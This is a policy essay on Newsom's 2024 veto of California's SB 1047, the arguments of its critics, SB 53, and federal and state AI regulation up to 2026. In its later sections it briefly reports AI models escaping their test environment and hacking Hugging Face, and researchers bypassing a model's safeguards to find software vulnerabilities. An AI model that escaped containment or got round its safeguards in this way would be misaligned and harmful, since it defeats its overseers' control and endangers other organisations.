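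Ball thought Newsom had a point about size, and cited OpenAI's o1 models, released in mid-September. Developers had mostly improved their models by using more compute in training, but OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, which used more compute each time someone asked it a question. By Ball's account, o1 led the benchmarks although it apparently fell below SB 1047's compute threshold, and the smaller o1-mini did very well in mathematics. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered that threshold in response, but the bill's cost test would still have exempted models that were cheap to train. The o1 models showed that the threshold would miss some capable systems, but they did not show that the largest ones were safe, and Ball expected developers to keep building larger models as well.

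Newsom came closest to the libertarians when he wrote that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. The R Street Institute had likewise argued for regulating what AI systems do in practice rather than how powerful they are. In a line-by-line rebuttal, Mowshowitz replied that the bill did not regulate functions. He said that it dealt with whether a model was safe to release, and that once the weights of a dangerous model are public, a rule against harmful uses cannot stop criminals or hostile states. He was right about the catastrophic harms the bill addressed, but Newsom's other examples, such as decisions that use sensitive data, involve risks that the bill was never meant to cover.

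Newsom also wanted regulation to be based on "empirical evidence and science" and to keep pace with the technology. His demand for evidence resembles Ball's demand for proof, but Newsom did not say what evidence would have been enough. As for keeping pace, the bill already required developers to review their safety plans every year to account for changes in models and industry practice.

Newsom mentioned innovation, the libertarians' main concern, only briefly and offered no evidence that the bill would harm it. Mowshowitz checked share prices for signs of the damage R Street had predicted. AI-related shares did not move noticeably on 17 September, when traders on the prediction market Polymarket cut the chance of Newsom signing the bill from 46 to 20 per cent. They did not jump on the first trading day after the veto either. This is evidence against a large effect on companies such as Nvidia,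 which makes the chips for training AI, but share prices are a poor measure of the effect on startups or free open models.

Newsom contradicted the libertarians on other points. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action," he wrote, and he called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe consequences for bad actors. He said he disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve." He also said California might well need to act alone if Congress did not act, whereas Ball and R Street wanted the federal government to take the lead.

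### Reactions, and the fear of something worse

In *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, an article for R Street, Thierer welcomed the veto as a victory for "policy pragmatism". He quoted Newsom on innovation, science and keeping pace with technology, but left out the passages about acting before a catastrophe and about California acting alone. Readers could have thought Newsom was a closer ally than he was.

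Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback that left AI companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these criticisms while it could still be amended. Calvin called the decision a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Another sponsor, Economic Security California Action, blamed the technology industry's influence.

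Ball also found "a lot of contradictions" in the message, though he thought Newsom had been wise to veto a bill that tried to do too much at once. Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills that session, and Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the next day, that the governor's emphasis on context pointed towards "use-based" regulation, in which the government writes special rules for AI in each industry. Ball thought such rules would be premature because businesses were still working out what AI was good for. He also expected the rules to spread, because officials define terms like "critical infrastructure" so broadly that they include casinos and ballparks. California already required companies bidding for state contracts to document their use of generative AI, and Ball told Lawfare that a bidder might do the work on paper to avoid that requirement.

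Ball preferred what he called conduct-based regulation. It assumes that existing law already sets reasonable standards for how people and companies behave, whatever tools they use, and that legislators should change it only when experience reveals a gap. His example of a gap was malicious deepfakes, because some states gave victims little protection. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who hosted the podcast, objected that regulating AI by use was the only realistic future. He gave the example of lawyers, who must check that the cases cited in a brief written with AI exist, and he thought other professions would need their own rules. His example also fits Ball's approach, because lawyers already have a duty not to mislead judges. The two men differed mainly over whether legislators should write new rules before a problem appears.

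R Street was in a similar position. It wanted policymakers to focus on uses, yet warned that Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, which regulated a use, raised many of the same concerns about innovation as SB 1047. Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* separated two questions that the debate had conflated: whether a law regulates models or the systems people build with them, and how strict it is. Timothy Lee, who wrote it, preferred regulating systems, but considered SB 1047 "a light touch bill in some ways" and accepted that rules on systems could be more burdensome. On that view, the libertarians had helped defeat a narrow law without securing a lighter one. Ball seems to have seen the risk, and suggested that both camps work together on separate bills for audits, whistleblower protection and transparency.

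### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom's stated reasons may not have been his real ones. Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a broader bill, and noted that he had worried about SB 1047's "chilling effect" only weeks earlier. That worry gave him little reason to want smaller models covered too. Mowshowitz thought concern for the industry, lobbying and presidential ambition were more plausible explanations, but he inferred this from inconsistencies in the veto message and had no direct evidence of Newsom's thinking.

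Newsom's remarks suggest that he was undecided for some time. Days before the veto he said the bill was one of those where "it depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). The newspaper reported that Meta and Google had spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state between January and June, but that sum covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. One of them, Ron Conway, lobbied hard against the bill, according to Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. It also said Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist. These facts show that opponents had access to the governor,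 but not that this access decided the matter. That year he also signed a bill on children's social media feeds that the industry had opposed.

Opposition from members of Congress made a veto politically easier for Newsom, whether or not it changed his mind. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, and Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, issued a statement on 13 August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited both when it urged a veto. A group of members wrote to Newsom on 15 August. After the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter to the Assembly's speaker, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers considered this opposition and industry lobbying key factors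 in the veto.

Newsom also faced pressure to sign the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that more than a hundred Hollywood figures had backed it. Ball helped the polling group AIPI write more neutral questions for a survey, which still found 62 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. Most voters had probably given the bill little thought, so Newsom could oppose the majority with little political risk.

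None of these accounts names R Street, the Cato Institute or Ball as a reason for the veto. Newsom's preference for regulating uses of AI resembles R Street's, but many companies and academics had made the same argument. The critics' influence on the bill's text is easier to trace. Calvin said that people who criticized the bill in detail online had helped change it, particularly which models it covered. The host of his debate with Ball wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but gave Ball and other critics some of the credit for improving it.

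## What later laws and events show, 2025 to 2026

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against the bill, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025, according to Senator Wiener's office. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the group's recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had vetoed, except that they barely covered legal liability.

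The report supported parts of both camps' arguments. It advised legislators to consider "marginal risk", meaning dangers beyond those that society already accepts from technologies such as search engines, which is close to the point Ball had made with his MacBook example. But it also recommended that developers disclose their risk assessments, because they know the most about their models, and it cited tobacco companies that had hidden what they knew about lung cancer.

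Wiener used some of these recommendations in SB 53, which legislators narrowed in early September 2025 to meet industry objections. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the bill became law on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

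| Subject | Final SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, 30 per cent for repeat violations, after harm or imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need for harm |
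| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

SB 53 resembles the first half of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, under which each company would write its own safety plan and be barred from breaking it or lying about it. The law leaves out the second half, liability after a catastrophe. Victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law, and Transformer noted that published plans might help a court decide what counts as reasonable care.

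Ball had just left the White House, where he was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He told Transformer that SB 53 would not address what most Americans worried about, but that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, which publishes Reason magazine, was more favorable. It called SB 53 a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047 and praised it for dealing with "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". That description is wrong, because SB 53 concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which were as hypothetical in 2025 as SB 1047's critical harms had been a year earlier. SB 53 addressed the same kind of risk as SB 1047 but imposed different duties, which was enough to win the foundation's approval.

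The foundation worried that the compute threshold would go out of date. It estimated that training becomes twice as efficient every 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the compute, and fall outside the law. The state's technology department can recommend a new threshold, but only the legislature can adopt one. The foundation also feared that quarterly risk summaries would become a formality, although the law lets developers propose another reasonable schedule.

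Safety advocates thought the law was too weak. Transformer wrote that without audits, the law relied more on trust than verification, since the state would probably learn of a broken promise only if an employee reported it. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) blamed industry lobbying for the loss of safety and liability provisions.

### The first eleven months of SB 53

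Developers kept releasing models after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June. In November, the two companies released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in the world and GPT-6.2 Astra second. SB 53 did not cause the year's best-known interruptions. The federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable for almost three weeks in June, and OpenAI chose to pause part of its training in August.

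The first public accusation of a breach came within weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety plan required. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. The company admitted that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

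The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53. A company that writes its own rules can make them vague or change them when they become inconvenient. The penalties are also modest. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack, though the company disclosed it anyway. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes damage on a catastrophic scale. The September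 2025 amendments had limited several kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm. The final SB 1047 also covered events that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, such as a critical failure of a developer's controls, so under that bill OpenAI might have had to report the hack within 72 hours.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener called the gap a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now also wanted a stronger law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the company's request that SB 53 require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The critics had objected in 2024 to duties like this one that began before a model's release.

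In September, Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). California adopted what the governor's office called the country's first standards for independent audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

OpenAI's request is evidence against Y Combinator's prediction that companies would leave California to escape regulation, at least for the largest firms. It is weaker evidence about startups, because there is no record of founders who decide not to train a large model, and SB 53 places only light duties on companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

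### Open models

The critics also predicted that SB 1047 would suppress open models. Open models trail the best closed ones, but in August 2026 The Next Web put the gap at only months and noted that many of the open models were Chinese.

SB 1047 can't have caused this, and SB 53 probably didn't, because it does not require developers to guard against what other people do with modified copies of their models. The cause is more likely financial. Ball has written that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. A company that gives away its weights has less chance to do that.

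Ball has become less enthusiastic about open models. In June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he called himself a "spiritual supporter of open source" but said the economics and national security problems were "pretty rough". He expected open models to lag for a while but do well in the long run. He was more hopeful about robotics, where a lawnmower company, for instance, could use an open model because it would never train its own. In mid-2026, Ball joined OpenAI, which mainly sells access to closed models, to lead a team on frontier AI policy. He said he would still keep an independent public voice.

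Neither the steady model releases under SB 53 nor the lag in open models shows how SB 1047's liability rules would have worked. Under SB 53, large companies have published safety plans and kept launching models, but the law did not expose them to a state lawsuit over whether they had taken reasonable care. Open models fell behind without SB 1047, but they might have fallen further behind with it, because the bill would have made their developers plan for other people's modifications.

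### The argument for federal law

In June 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly, Ball and Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that Congress should pre-empt state laws on AI safety. In 2025, supporters of pre-emption in Congress sought a broader moratorium covering many kinds of state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) called state laws "safe for now".

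Thierer proposed a narrower version in his testimony to the House that September, eleven days before SB 53 became law. He asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models and the companies that build them, but to leave states free to punish harmful uses of AI under general laws. He argued that one state's rules affect the whole country and that state officials lack technical expertise and access to classified intelligence. He wanted to put the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in charge. He said Congress might also consider "light-touch" rules of its own, including transparency requirements or tailored liability rules. On those points, he and Wiener disagreed largely about which government should act.

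The argument about expertise has since weakened. Ball wrote in June 2026 that officials had fired CAISI's new head, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him. CAISI's other staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order during much of that spring's alarm over AI hacking.

States kept legislating in the meantime. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act requires developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), described SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

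The three states' frontier safety laws have converged on published plans and incident reports, although Thierer had warned of a patchwork of conflicting rules. Their deadlines still differ, and only Illinois' requires audits. Ball came to see the states as useful places to try out policy, though he still wanted Congress to turn their transparency laws into a federal one. He thought the real patchwork problems came from measures such as Illinois' ban on AI mental-health services.

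By then Congress had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which Ball considered imperfect but serious. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote it, wanted both state and federal regulators to enforce the safety rules, which was not what Thierer had asked for. In August, The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

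### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of Fable

On 2 June 2026, while Congress debated, Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that the order told agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release frontier models. Under the framework, the government could see a model up to 30 days before its planned release to trusted partners. An earlier draft had said 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). The final order stated that the framework did not authorise any mandatory licence.

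Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government ordered it under export-control law to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern.

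Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, and it trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that in the meantime the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

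In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, dated 26 June, Ball argued that the supposedly voluntary order had created a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime whose requirements nobody knew, not even the government. He predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard. He was too pessimistic, as Fable returned five days later. The directive also rested on export-control powers rather than the June order. But his complaint about unwritten requirements was sound. Anthropic made a similar one, even though it wanted the government to have a legal power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process.

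If Anthropic's account is accurate, federal officials withdrew Fable from hundreds of millions of people over a minor finding, without a published standard. That fits the libertarian warning about fear better than SB 1047 does, although Ball and Thierer had wanted federal officials in charge. Calvin had predicted in 2024 that, after a catastrophe, a few national security officials would make hurried decisions in private. The episode resembles his prediction, except that no catastrophe came first.

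The investor Marc Andreessen blamed the crackdown on people who had warned about AI risk. Ball disagreed. He wrote that the government was acting because of real progress in AI, and that those who had spent the previous year playing down the danger had left officials unprepared. He singled out a leaked draft order for its dismissal of catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion".

As an alternative, he proposed that private auditors, certified by the government, check whether AI companies followed their own safety plans and how they used powerful models internally. The government could require AI companies to be certified, or reward certified companies with protection from liability. He thought private bodies could pay for scarce experts and move faster than an agency. He also wanted the rules to apply to companies instead of models, because training keeps getting cheaper and future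 models may change from day to day.

The plan partly resembles SB 1047's outside audits, which Ball had distrusted. It differs most on liability, because Ball suggests shielding companies from it, whereas SB 1047 would have given them a new duty. He conceded that auditors would at first check companies against standards the companies had written themselves, but said nobody else yet knew how to write better ones. Ball is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of auditing, and was about to join a company that the plan would cover.

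### The evidence Ball had asked for

In 2024 Ball promised to change his mind about laws like SB 1047 if better evidence of danger appeared, and on cybersecurity it has. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and "all but the most skilled human security experts". Anthropic was judging its own product, but the hack of Hugging Face was an attack on a real company, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

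Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the Guardian that people should prepare for "ongoing, persistent" attacks from AI systems. The Next Web identified open models as the source of the threat. Lehane said defenders would need "really superior models", which his company sells, so his forecast is weaker evidence than the breakouts.

R Street's case against the bill relied heavily on the premise that dangerous capabilities were hypothetical. The breakouts show that this is no longer true of cyberattacks, though none of them involved biological weapons or did damage on the scale of SB 1047's critical harms. Ball now calls the risks serious and says hacking capabilities arrived roughly when he expected.

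These events do not show that a duty of reasonable care would have prevented them. Such a duty should discourage lapses like OpenAI's failure to confirm that its test environment was isolated, but the company already had strong reasons to avoid that lapse, and nobody knows whether the threat of a lawsuit would have added much. If the greater danger comes from open models, Mowshowitz's argument that safeguards matter little once anyone can remove them becomes more important. But many of those models are Chinese, and a California court would have had little power over a Chinese company that posts its weights online for free.
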